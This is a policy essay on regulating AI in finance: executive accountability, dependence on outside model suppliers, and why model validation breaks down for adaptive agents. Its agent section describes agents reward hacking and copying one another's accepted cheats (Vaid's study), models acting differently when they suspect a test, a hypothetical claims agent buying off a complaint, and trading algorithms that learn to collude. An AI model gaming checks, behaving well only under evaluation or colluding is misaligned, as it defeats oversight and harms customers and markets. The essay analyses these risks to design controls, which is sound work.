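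The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a hard case in *Senior managers liable under UK regulatory regime decisions made AI*. A manager approves a tool that tested well, after being advised that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly in ways nobody can yet prevent. The manager's firm adds imperfect safeguards. Customers now wait two days instead of a month, and 95 percent of them get the same result as before, but the tool fails the other 5 percent badly. At the bank with 50,000 loan applications a year, that would be 2,500 people.

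The lawyers see strong arguments that this manager is not personally culpable, but consider the point arguable under the current rules. Much would depend on what the manager did after the launch. A manager who learned of the failures in the first week and limited the tool to simple cases would have a good defence. Even a careful original approval would not give a good defence to a manager who had no monitoring and learned of the failures from a newspaper a year later.

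In July, the FCA published *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills's report on AI in retail finance. Mills graded AI by how much it leaves to people and judged how well the senior managers regime would work at each level. The middle column of this table applies his levels to the loan tool.

| Level and human role | The loan tool at this level | Mills's view of the senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|
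| 1. Operator | The officer uses it to look up figures | Works |
| 2. Collaborator | The officer and the tool assess the file together | Works |
| 3. Consultant | It recommends a refusal and the officer decides | Works, but the officer may need to challenge the output effectively |
| 4. Approver | It prepares the refusal and the officer authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
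| 5. Observer | It refuses applicants within set limits and the officer monitors | Meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is less firm than it looks in the table. If an officer stops reading the files and accepts every recommendation, the tool has moved from level 3 to level 4, even though the software has not changed and the bank's records may still describe it as advisory. Mills hoped that better assurance tools, and perhaps less opaque models, would help managers take reasonable steps. He also called for guidance that adapts as firms delegate more.

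The industry was divided on how much guidance it wanted. Most participants in Bank of England roundtables in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to a letter to ministers from two deputy governors, Breeden and Woods (2026). The lobby group TheCityUK told the Mills review that its members wanted clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some favoured worked examples, while others wanted proof of a problem first. These positions are compatible, because a firm can be content with broad rules while its executives want to know what conduct would get them fined.

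In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In late November, the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA thereby settled who is accountable, which few people had disputed, but it didn't specify how much testing or monitoring is enough.

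A named executive can be held accountable for a model that nobody can explain, provided the regulator judges the executive's decisions and not the model's reasoning. A head of lending is already accountable for 200 loan officers, though she can't explain every judgement they make. She can choose where they work, cap what they approve, sample their files and dismiss poor performers, and she can do most of this with a language model too. But one model can make the same mistake in every branch on the same morning, while the officers' mistakes differ. Reasonable steps for the loan tool should therefore probably include a way to stop it quickly and a fallback that the bank has tested.

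If an executive approves a model without knowing roughly how often it fails, a regulator could fairly fault the executive for approving it, without having to establish why the model refused any particular applicant.

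## General-purpose models bought from outside suppliers

Most financial firms rent the general-purpose models they use. The executive who approves one usually cannot inspect how the supplier trained it, decide when it changes, or keep an old version running after the supplier switches it off.

Firms increasingly depend on outside suppliers for their most important AI systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA, found that suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated high in materiality, up from 35 percent two years earlier. Across all AI systems, the share rose from 33 to 39 percent (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

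Suppose a home insurer handles 60,000 claims a year with a tool that its staff built on a rented language model. The tool reads the customer's account, the repair invoices and the policy, then recommends paying or refusing the claim, and an adjuster decides. The supplier announces that in 60 days it will replace the model with a newer version and switch off the old one.

### What regulators ask of the buyer

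American, Canadian and Singaporean regulators all hold a firm responsible for the models it buys, but they differ on what the firm should do about them.

SR 26-2, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies, has a short section on vendor products. It says a bank should understand the conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance of a model it buys, and keep checking the model's results. The same principles apply even when the vendor withholds the code, data or methodology. The agencies allow an outside party to do the validation, so one specialist could in theory examine a popular model for many banks. The guidance does not apply to the claims tool, because the insurer is not a bank and generative AI is excluded. That exclusion would also cover a similar tool at a bank, which could only borrow the section's reasoning.

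Canada's Guideline E-23 will cover the tool from May 2027. Since OSFI expects a new review when a model changes, the insurer would have to review the new version even though it didn't ask for the change. Under a separate guideline on third parties, B-10, OSFI also holds institutions accountable for work they outsource and expects them to plan for a critical supplier failing or leaving.

Singapore's final guidelines make institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). According to Bird & Bird's summary, the 2025 draft called for due diligence, contractual protections and contingency plans for third-party AI, and for "compensatory testing" where a supplier discloses too little.

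The industry group ASIFMA asked the Singapore regulator what would count as inadequate disclosure for a commercial model. The question was fair because no leading developer fully discloses its training data to customers, so a strict reading of "inadequate" would require every institution to run extra tests on every commercial model it uses. ASIFMA also argued that suppliers should remain accountable for what they control. That would be reasonable if the regulator had authority over suppliers, but in most cases it has authority only over the institutions.

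In the United States, the NAIC's bulletin tells insurers to vet suppliers of data and AI systems before relying on them. It also says insurers should include contract terms, "where appropriate and available", that let the insurer audit the supplier or receive an independent auditor's report, and that require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The word "available" allows for suppliers that refuse such terms.

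The NAIC has also looked for a way to reach suppliers directly. In 2024 it set up a task force on third-party data and models, which circulated a framework in late 2025 that relied on suppliers registering with state regulators. Registration would be simplest for specialist vendors. A company that sells roof-condition scores knows that its customers are insurers, whereas an AI developer may not know that someone is using its model to settle claims.

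### When the supplier replaces the model

The insurer can learn a lot by running both versions on the same past claims, for example 2,000 that senior adjusters have already decided.

| Type of claim | Claims tested | Old version's errors | New version's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes | 150 | 6 (4%) | 30 (20%) |
| Everything else | 1,850 | 74 (4%) | 30 (1.6%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 60 (3%) |

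The supplier was right that the new version is better, since the tool's total errors would fall from about 2,400 to 1,800 a year. An insurer that looked only at this total would approve the change. But errors on burst pipes would rise from about 180 to 900 a year, perhaps because plumbers write invoices by hand and the new version treats an illegible line as missing evidence.

If the insurer finds this in the first fortnight, it can rewrite the prompt and test again, or send all burst-pipe claims, about 375 a month, straight to adjusters. It could also ask the supplier to keep the old version running for longer. If it moved to another supplier, it would have to repeat all its tests on an unfamiliar model.

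The insurer has to get other facts from the supplier. It should ask what changed besides the model, because a new safety filter or a change in the hosting software can also alter the answers. It should also ask whether a version with a fixed name stays fixed, what faults other customers have reported, and whether the supplier uses claim files for training. The insurer can partly check whether the version stays fixed by running the same 200 claims every night and looking for a jump in the number of changed recommendations, since a few will change by chance anyway.

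The insurer cannot find out exactly which documents shaped how the model identifies a valid invoice, or whether the new version has become worse at a kind of claim missing from the insurer's 2,000 files, such as damage from a type of storm the region has not had yet. The supplier probably doesn't know these things either.

### What European law makes the supplier disclose

The EU AI Act gives firms that build on general-purpose models a right to some of this information. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to prepare documentation for those firms and keep it up to date. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026, with the same maximum fines as for high-risk systems. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

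The documentation must describe the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the architecture and number of parameters, the form and maximum size of inputs, and how to connect the model to other software. It must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. An insurer in the EU that built its own claims tool on the model would be entitled to all this. If it bought a finished tool from a software company instead, that company would receive the documentation, and the insurer would depend on what the company passed on.

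The documentation is of limited help when a provider changes the model version. The Act requires the provider to describe the new model, but not to give customers advance notice, list the tasks on which it does worse, or include test results in the documentation for customers. The provider may also withhold trade secrets. Providers of the most powerful models must document their evaluations for the Commission's AI Office, but the Office has no duty to share them with an insurer. Many developers publish test results anyway, though seldom on the kinds of documents an insurer handles, such as a plumber's invoice.

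Most of the leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that goes a little further. When a customer requests information it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, signatories agree to answer, normally within 14 days, which would leave the insurer time to act on the answer.

The Act is stricter about suppliers to high-risk systems. The system's builder and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs to comply with the law. Home insurance claims are not on the high-risk list, so the Act does not require such an agreement for the claims tool. The insurer would be entitled to one if it used the same model to price life insurance.

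### One update, many firms

A supplier's model update that causes trouble at one insurer may cause the same trouble at others on the same day. This is more likely when more insurers share a supplier.

British figures suggest heavy concentration in computing and somewhat less in models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the three most common suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44 percent of model providers and 33 percent of data providers, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. By 2026 the top three had 79 percent of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article, which adds that only about 100 firms completed the later survey in full.

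The 44 percent figure for models may have been too low in 2024 and may be too low now. It is based on the suppliers that firms named. A firm that buys a claims tool, a chatbot and a document reader from three software companies would name three suppliers, even if all three products run on the same language model.

When many firms rely on one supplier, a single fault can harm them all at once, even if the average amount of harm is no higher. Suppose every supplier has a 5 percent chance each year of releasing a seriously faulty update. If twenty insurers use twenty unrelated suppliers, an average of one insurer a year will be hit, and the chance of five or more being hit in the same year is about 0.3 percent. If all twenty use the same supplier, the average is still one insurer a year, but all twenty are hit together in one year out of twenty, on average, and none are hit in the other years.

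A bad year that hits twenty insurers at once costs more than twenty separate bad years. A single insurer can send its claims to temporary adjusters until it fixes the tool, but twenty insurers would compete for the same adjusters. The fault may also be hard to spot within any one firm. At the invented insurer, the new version makes about 60 more errors a month on burst-pipe claims, which a busy manager might put down to a cold winter. Twenty similar insurers would have about 1,200 more errors a month between them, but nobody adds up their figures.

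Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting banks and airlines within hours. That failure was obvious because the machines stopped. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The company's own tests had looked good, and it began withdrawing the update three days later, after users complained. A claims tool with a similar fault would keep running without an error message, but it might become more likely to accept whatever is in the last document in the file.

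Wraight reported that 40 percent of firms in the 2026 survey rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and that 63 percent expected it to be one within three years.

### Supervising the supplier directly

Two European regimes let financial regulators deal with a supplier themselves. Both depend on officials first naming the supplier as critical.

In November 2025, EU regulators named 19 companies as critical technology providers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risk in finance. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The regulators can demand documents, inspect premises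 and recommend changes. They can fine a company that refuses to cooperate up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months. A company may reject a recommendation, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its service.

In Britain, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", which the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee jointly. In July 2026, the Treasury first designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). These nine must follow six fundamental rules that resemble the broad principles for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring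 UK critical third parties regime to life’*. British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM develop models, but they are on the lists because of the other technology that financial firms rent from them. An insurer can rent another developer's model through one of these companies' clouds. Regulators would then oversee the company that delivers the model, but not the developer that decides what goes into the next version.

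Even if the Treasury designated the insurer's model supplier, that would not settle the burst-pipe problem. Oversight in Britain covers only the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The supplier would have to manage changes to its critical service systematically and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. A day-long outage would clearly be an incident, but misread invoices might not be, because the model would still be answering every request on time.

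The Treasury's designation of BlackRock may be a step towards wider oversight, because BlackRock supplies models that many firms share. They are part of Aladdin, a platform that investment firms use to manage portfolios and estimate their risks. The law does not limit the number of designations, but the government expects to make few. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and the Treasury has so far acted only on the cloud part of that request. According to Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England, a group of firms and officials called the AI Consortium has been studying the concentration of model suppliers.

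### Can contracts do the work instead?

The industry body techUK argued in November 2026 that British finance can stay in control of technology it doesn't own, provided firms have capability, control and choice. A firm that rents a model would most obviously get control through its contract. The insurer could negotiate six months' notice of a new version, the right to run both versions side by side, prompt reports of faults and help with moving to another supplier. With six months' notice instead of 60 days', it could probably fix its burst-pipe problem before any customer noticed.

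The survey gives reason to doubt that contracts achieve this much. Only 24 percent of firms reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built. Although 81 percent said they relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, a firm can rely on a contract without having had much influence over its wording. More than half said that applying model risk principles to suppliers' models was a governance difficulty.

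ASIFMA, which has about 150 members, including large banks, told Singapore's regulator that suppliers often change their AI products without notifying customers. It was asking for lighter duties, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. It proposed that notification rules focus on general-purpose AI providers that firms contract with directly, and leave out vendors that just add an AI feature to their products. Its members apparently think they can get notice from a company like OpenAI, but not from every vendor of ordinary business software, such as expenses tools.

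techUK is partly right about choice. Model suppliers compete hard for financial customers, and many let them choose a dated version and announce in advance when they will retire it. The top three model suppliers also had a smaller share in 2024 than the top three in cloud computing. But choice only helps a customer that can switch, and the insurer's prompts, tests and staff habits all fit one model. And if the insurer pays $200,000 a year to a developer with billions in revenue, it will probably get the standard terms.

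Those terms commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the insurer misses the fault, the tool makes 60 extra errors a month for six months, and each costs $3,000 to fix. The insurer loses about $1.1 million and recovers no more than $200,000, even if it proves the supplier was at fault. So the contract gives the supplier little financial reason to take more care.

Regulators can improve a weak buyer's position by prescribing contract terms. DORA does this for EU financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. Where the service supports a critical function, the contract must include rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period when the customer leaves. A supplier must accept these terms to win any European bank as a customer, and a small insurer gets the same terms. Customers can also share the cost of one audit, which makes the audit right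 more useful to firms that couldn't afford their own.

This is a better approach than telling each firm to negotiate harder, and insurance regulators elsewhere could copy it without designating anybody. They could add a minimum notice period for new model versions, which matters more to the insurer than a right to visit a data centre. But a contract can only make a supplier share what it knows. A developer with millions of customers has probably never tested its model on handwritten plumbers' invoices, so the insurer would still have to test the model on its own 2,000 claims.

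## Where model controls fail for adaptive and agentic systems

The home insurer can test its claims tool on 2,000 old claims because the tool does one job and only makes recommendations. Suppose the insurer turns the tool into an agent that emails customers for missing documents, books inspections, looks up repair prices and pays claims of up to $5,000 without waiting for an adjuster. It also keeps notes on past cases and uses them when handling new ones.

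Model risk management assumes that a system stays the same after the firm approves it, has a defined purpose, and produces estimates that the firm can compare with what later happened. It also assumes that a person decides whether to act on the output, that the system's errors are largely separate from those of other models, and that the system behaves in use as it did in tests. None of these six assumptions was perfectly true of the old credit score, but they were close enough for the controls to work. All six are less reliable for the claims agent.

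The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies built several of these assumptions into SR 26-2, which defines a model by its "quantitative estimates" and advises developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose. Agents are a poor fit for this guidance and will remain so when they are no longer new, which is a better reason to leave them out than the novelty the agencies cited.

### How far financial firms use agents

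Fifty-one percent of banks were piloting AI agents by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting about large American banks. A pilot can be very small, and the figure does not show what the agents were allowed to do.

In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, firms worldwide reported using generative and agentic AI more widely than supervised learning, the technique behind most machine-learning credit scores. The comparison groups generative and agentic AI together, so a bank whose staff draft emails with a chatbot is counted alongside a bank with a payments agent. The most common uses at the pilot stage or beyond were internal, led by process automation at 79 percent. More than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI but still reported high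 maturity in generative and agentic systems. That budget would barely pay for one engineer, so many of them presumably bought a packaged product.

In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advised skepticism about claims of AI adoption because firms have no clear definition to work from and no good way to measure the return. British firms told the Bank of England in 2024 that only 2 percent of their AI uses made decisions with full autonomy. Agents that pay claims by themselves are probably still unusual in late 2026, while agents that collect documents or write code are common. Even so, a senior executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues in October that AI could do major damage to banking and markets within six months.

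### Change after approval

A model that adjusts itself can change substantially through small steps that never trigger a new validation. For example, a lender's credit-scoring model might refit itself every week to the latest repayment data, and the lender's policy might require a new validation whenever the approval rate moves by more than one percentage point from the previous week. If the rate starts at 60 percent and rises by 0.4 points a week, it reaches 80 percent after 50 weeks without triggering a validation. If the policy instead compared each week's version with the last validated one, it would require a validation in the third week, when the total change reaches 1.2 points.

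When the PRA consulted on SS1/23, British banks objected that automatically rerunning performance tests on self-adjusting models would take too much computing, for example in algorithmic trading. The PRA replied that banks must manage the risk of small recalibrations adding up to a material, untested change, but it did not insist on a test after every adjustment. It also merged its expectation for self-adjusting models into the one for all model changes. In its October 2025 slides, the PRA gave two triggers for repeating development tests: a material change, and a series of changes to a dynamic model that become material in total. It also recommended tracking immaterial changes, since otherwise a bank can't know when they have added up to a material one.

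OSFI's written rules are stricter. E-23 lists parameter changes among those that prompt a review, so on a literal reading the lender's score would need one every week. But OSFI also has each institution define what counts as a material modification, and asks for a process to handle "autonomous re-parametrization", meaning a model that resets its own parameters. Neither regulator sets a numerical threshold for review. The American agencies only mention the frequency and scope of changes as factors in deciding when to validate.

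The lender should also track changes in individual decisions, because its approval rate could stay at 60 percent while one group of approved borrowers replaced another. It could rerun a fixed set of old applications, as the insurer did with its claims, and count the decisions that differ from those of the validated version.

The claims agent can change even if its language model, the part the insurer validated, does not. Suppose one builder's suspicious invoice turns out to be genuine, and the agent writes a note that this builder's invoices need no checking. It may then follow the note for years. The insurer can treat the notes as part of the model, save a copy each week and rerun its test claims with them. It can also delete the notes, but it would lose anything useful in them.

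### A purpose without approved means

OSFI expects a model's owner to define the model's purpose, including its scope and how people will use its outputs, and later to check that the model is still within that scope. "Settle home claims of up to $5,000" would seem to meet this expectation. A statement like that is enough for a credit formula, because the formula can do its task in only one way.

An agent can pursue its approved purpose by many methods. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle claims, and a customer's open complaint about a delay stops the agent from closing her claim. The agent offers her $300 to withdraw the complaint. The offer serves the approved purpose and costs little, but no compliance officer would have allowed it. The insurer could instruct the agent not to buy off complaints or use any other bad method its staff can think of, but the list would still be incomplete.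 Agents also don't follow instructions with full reliability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

The insurer can look for such methods by testing the agent on awkward claims and having staff read a random sample of its live actions. But staff will find a bad method in the sample only after some customers have taken the $300. A better response is to define the agent's purpose partly by its tools. If the payment system accepts only amounts owed under a policy, the agent cannot pay the $300, whatever its reasoning, although it could still promise to.

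### Actions in place of estimates

Outcomes analysis works best when a forecast doesn't affect the thing it forecasts. Suppose a bank's model estimates that half of 1,000 struggling borrowers will miss next month's payment. An AI agent contacts them all and offers later payment dates, and only 30 percent miss the payment. Either the estimate was too high or the offers worked, and the bank can't tell which from its records.

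A trading agent can make its own forecast look more accurate than it was. Suppose it expects the price of a thinly traded bond to fall, so it sells a large amount, and the sale itself drives the price down. The forecast would then be recorded as correct, even though the agent caused the fall it predicted.

The bank can solve its own problem with an experiment that withholds the offer from 200 borrowers chosen at random. Of these, 98 (49 percent) miss the payment, compared with 240 (30 percent) of the other 800. So the estimate was about right, and the offers prevented roughly 150 missed payments. Medical researchers have relied on this method for decades, and banks already use it to test marketing letters. The bank would have to justify leaving some borrowers without a helpful offer for a month.

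Even a well-run experiment measures only the result. If the agent had frightened borrowers by falsely telling them they were about to lose their homes, the repayment figures might have looked even better. To detect such threats, the bank has to read what the agent wrote. Unlike validators of models that only produce estimates, validators of agents therefore have to assess conduct as well as results.

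### Reliability over long tasks

Suppose the claims agent takes 20 steps to settle a claim, from reading the customer's account to sending the money, and gets each step right 99 percent of the time in the insurer's tests. If errors are independent, the chance of a claim with no errors is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, and this chance falls quickly as tasks get longer. With 60,000 claims a year, nearly 11,000 would contain at least one error.

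| Steps in the task | No errors, at 99% per step | No errors, at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

To get 99 percent of 20-step claims completely right, an agent could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps. A firm that approves an agent because every step passed a 99 percent threshold may underestimate how often the whole task goes wrong.

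Errors are rarely independent, however. Some claims are harder than others, and a claim with a handwritten invoice may cause errors at many steps. Suppose that 95 percent of claims are easy, with 99.9 percent reliability per step, and 5 percent are hard, with 82 percent. The average is still 99 percent per step, but about 93 percent of claims have no errors, because the errors are concentrated in a few claims. The insurer would see a better overall figure than the simple calculation predicts, and might not notice that about 98 percent of customers with hard claims get a result that contains an error.

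An early error can also cause later ones. If the agent copies a policy number wrongly at step 3, it may do everything afterwards correctly for the wrong policy. This makes the 18 percent of runs that contain an error worse, because one mistake can spoil seventeen more steps. The chance of an error-free run is still 82 percent, provided that each step is 99 percent reliable when all the earlier ones were right. Testing each step only with correct inputs would miss this problem.

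The strongest objection to the calculation is that a capable agent notices and repairs many of its own mistakes. If it corrects 80 percent of them before they matter, the failure rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and about 96 percent of claims end with no uncorrected error. This large improvement explains how agents can finish long tasks at all.

But the agent can reread an invoice more easily than it can recall a payment. If the 19 earlier steps allow corrections and the payment doesn't, the success rate is about 95 percent, and the payment step alone causes around a fifth of the remaining failures. Trying to fix a problem can also make it worse, as when an agent gets no confirmation of a payment and sends it again. The insurer should therefore test whole tasks, including some where an error has already occurred, and put its strictest checks just before the steps the agent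 can't undo.

### Action before review

At 20 steps a claim, the agent takes 1.2 million steps a year. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs, and 30 seconds is not much time to spot a wrong policy number. An adjuster who reviews only the finished claim sees it after the agent has emailed the customer and booked the inspector.

Having an adjuster approve only the payments is more practical. It would take 5,000 hours at five minutes per payment, and the adjuster would see each claim before it was paid. Reviewers often defer to a system that is usually right, so the adjuster would catch only some of the errors, but could at least stop an absurd payment.

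For some jobs even this is too slow. A bank that uses an agent to block fraudulent transfers has a few seconds to act, because an instant payment is very hard to recover. If the agent misreads a change in a data feed overnight and freezes 3,000 accounts, staff will learn about it from customer complaints. The bank could require approval for each freeze, but then the fraudsters would have the money before anyone reviewed the case. Better testing would make the mistake less likely. Staff still couldn't review each freeze in time, so the bank has to decide in advance how many accounts the agent may freeze before it must stop.

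### Errors that spread between systems

Most validation examines one model at a time, which is adequate if faults in different models are largely unrelated. That assumption is weaker when models share a supplier, and weaker still for agents, because they can learn from one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

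In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work. Of the agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the check had accepted the result, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some agents cheated without seeing a teammate do so. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence.

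Agents often cheated even when they could see that earlier cheats had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw this record still cheated. They could still learn a method from the rejected code. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

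Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds. Warnings were less effective once the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat. In a team experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20 percent when the record carried no verdict.

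Something similar could happen at the insurer. Suppose it runs 50 claims agents that share a log of settled claims, and its payment system requires an invoice for anything above $1,000. One agent relabels a builder's estimate as an invoice, and the system accepts it. The other agents see this in the log and do the same. A validator who had tested only one agent would have expected just a few such cases.

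The 94 percent figure does not predict what would happen in claims handling, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. A firm might therefore reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully, but it cannot safely rely on the maker's name. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

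Better testing could address most of this. The insurer can test its agents in groups, plant a violation in the log and see which agents copy it. Vaid's results also suggest starting a new conversation for each claim, which should limit how much cheating carries over from one claim to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 percent of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the rate was 39 percent.

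Trading algorithms are a harder case because they can harm a market even when none of them makes an error. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market in which several speculators had private information about an asset's value. Each used an algorithm that tried different trades and repeated the profitable ones. Competing speculators trade aggressively on what they know, which moves the price and reduces everyone's profit. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

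The algorithms reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could tell from the price that someone had traded too aggressively, and they learned to retaliate until aggressive trading was no longer profitable. When there was a lot of random trading, they couldn't detect aggressive trades, but a flaw in how they learned had the same effect. An algorithm that tried an aggressive trade and lost money through bad luck seldom tried again, so it never learned that such trades were profitable on average. Since all the algorithms had this flaw, they all came to trade cautiously.

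Simulated algorithms get an enormous number of practice rounds in a market whose rules never change, whereas real traders use different software and face constant news, so it is fair to doubt that the simulated results carry over to real markets. Evidence from German petrol stations makes them harder to dismiss. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only when both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

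A bank that validated its own trading algorithm would find that the algorithm followed its instructions, kept within its limits and made money. The harm falls on other investors, who trade at worse prices, and only someone who can compare several firms' orders can see it. More thorough validation inside each bank would not help much, and might even lead the bank to approve the algorithm sooner.

### Tests and real use

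Old claims are convenient for testing the agent because the insurer already knows the answers, but the customers who made them were dealing with an adjuster. Once people learn that the agent pays anything under $500 without an inspection, some will split a $2,000 claim into five. Past claims don't include this behaviour because it is a reaction to the agent. Credit scoring has always had a mild version of this problem, as applicants learned which answers helped, but they could not question the scoring model at length to find its weak points.

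The agent may also react to the test. Recent models often suspect that they are being evaluated. The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96 percent of cases in one test. This suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but a validator who sees only good behaviour in the test can't tell whether the suspicion contributed to it.

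The insurer can make its tests more realistic, for instance by running the agent on today's claims while adjusters make the real decisions. This removes the stale data and the obviously fake customer names. But the agent's emails would not reach customers, so no customer could argue back, and the lack of replies might reveal that it was a test.

The insurer can get the remaining evidence from a gradual launch, in which the agent settles 1,000 real claims and staff check them all. If the agent broke a rule in 2 of 1,000 test claims but 12 of the 1,000 real ones, the difference probably isn't due to chance, and the insurer should stop the launch and find out why. This comparison works whether the cause is cunning customers, messy documents or an agent that behaves better in tests. It can't rule out a rare failure that doesn't occur in the first thousand claims, or an agent that waits for a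 larger opportunity. Bankers would recognise the second risk from human fraud, which is often committed by trusted employees with clean records.

### What testing can and cannot repair

Better testing can prevent a failure if the firm can create the situation in advance and recognise a bad result. Much of what goes wrong with agents meets both conditions, and firms that blame the technology's novelty have often tested too little. The other failures need a control that works even when nobody foresaw them.

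| Assumption | Failures that better testing can repair | Failures that need another kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays the same | Gradual drift from the validated version | A harmful change that takes effect between checks |
| Its purpose is defined | Bad methods that testers think of | Bad methods that nobody thought of |
| Its output is an estimate | Confusing a forecast's accuracy with an action's effect | Irreversible harm in a single case |
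| A person stands before the action | Reviewers who miss too many errors | Actions too fast or too numerous to review |
| Errors are separate | Copying among one firm's agents | Collusion and shared faults across firms |
| Tests predict use | Stale data and unrealistic cases | An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test |

In the last column, only collusion and shared faults across firms clearly require an outside authority. The insurer can deal with most of the others by restricting what the agent can do. Capping the agent's payments at $500,000 a day would limit the loss from a corrupted note, a copied cheat or a method nobody imagined, even if the insurer did not know which had occurred. The cap would not help a customer whose valid claim the agent had refused.

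## Limits on what a system may do: trading algorithms and AI agents

If the home insurer caps its claims agent's payments at $500,000 a day, the payment system keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would exceed the cap, whatever the agent's reason. Validation provides evidence about how a system will probably behave, and a limit restricts the damage if that evidence is wrong.

Securities regulators have the most experience with limits, because brokers let software trade by itself long before banks considered AI agents. In June 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared banks' AI to trading software, which first gave people information, then worked alongside them and finally traded for them. Hsu saw banks' AI following the same path and advised banks to put controls between the stages, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

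### Checks before an order reaches the market

Some American brokers used to let customers with fast computers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, adopted in 2010. Brokers must now run automated checks on their customers' orders and their own before the orders reach the market.

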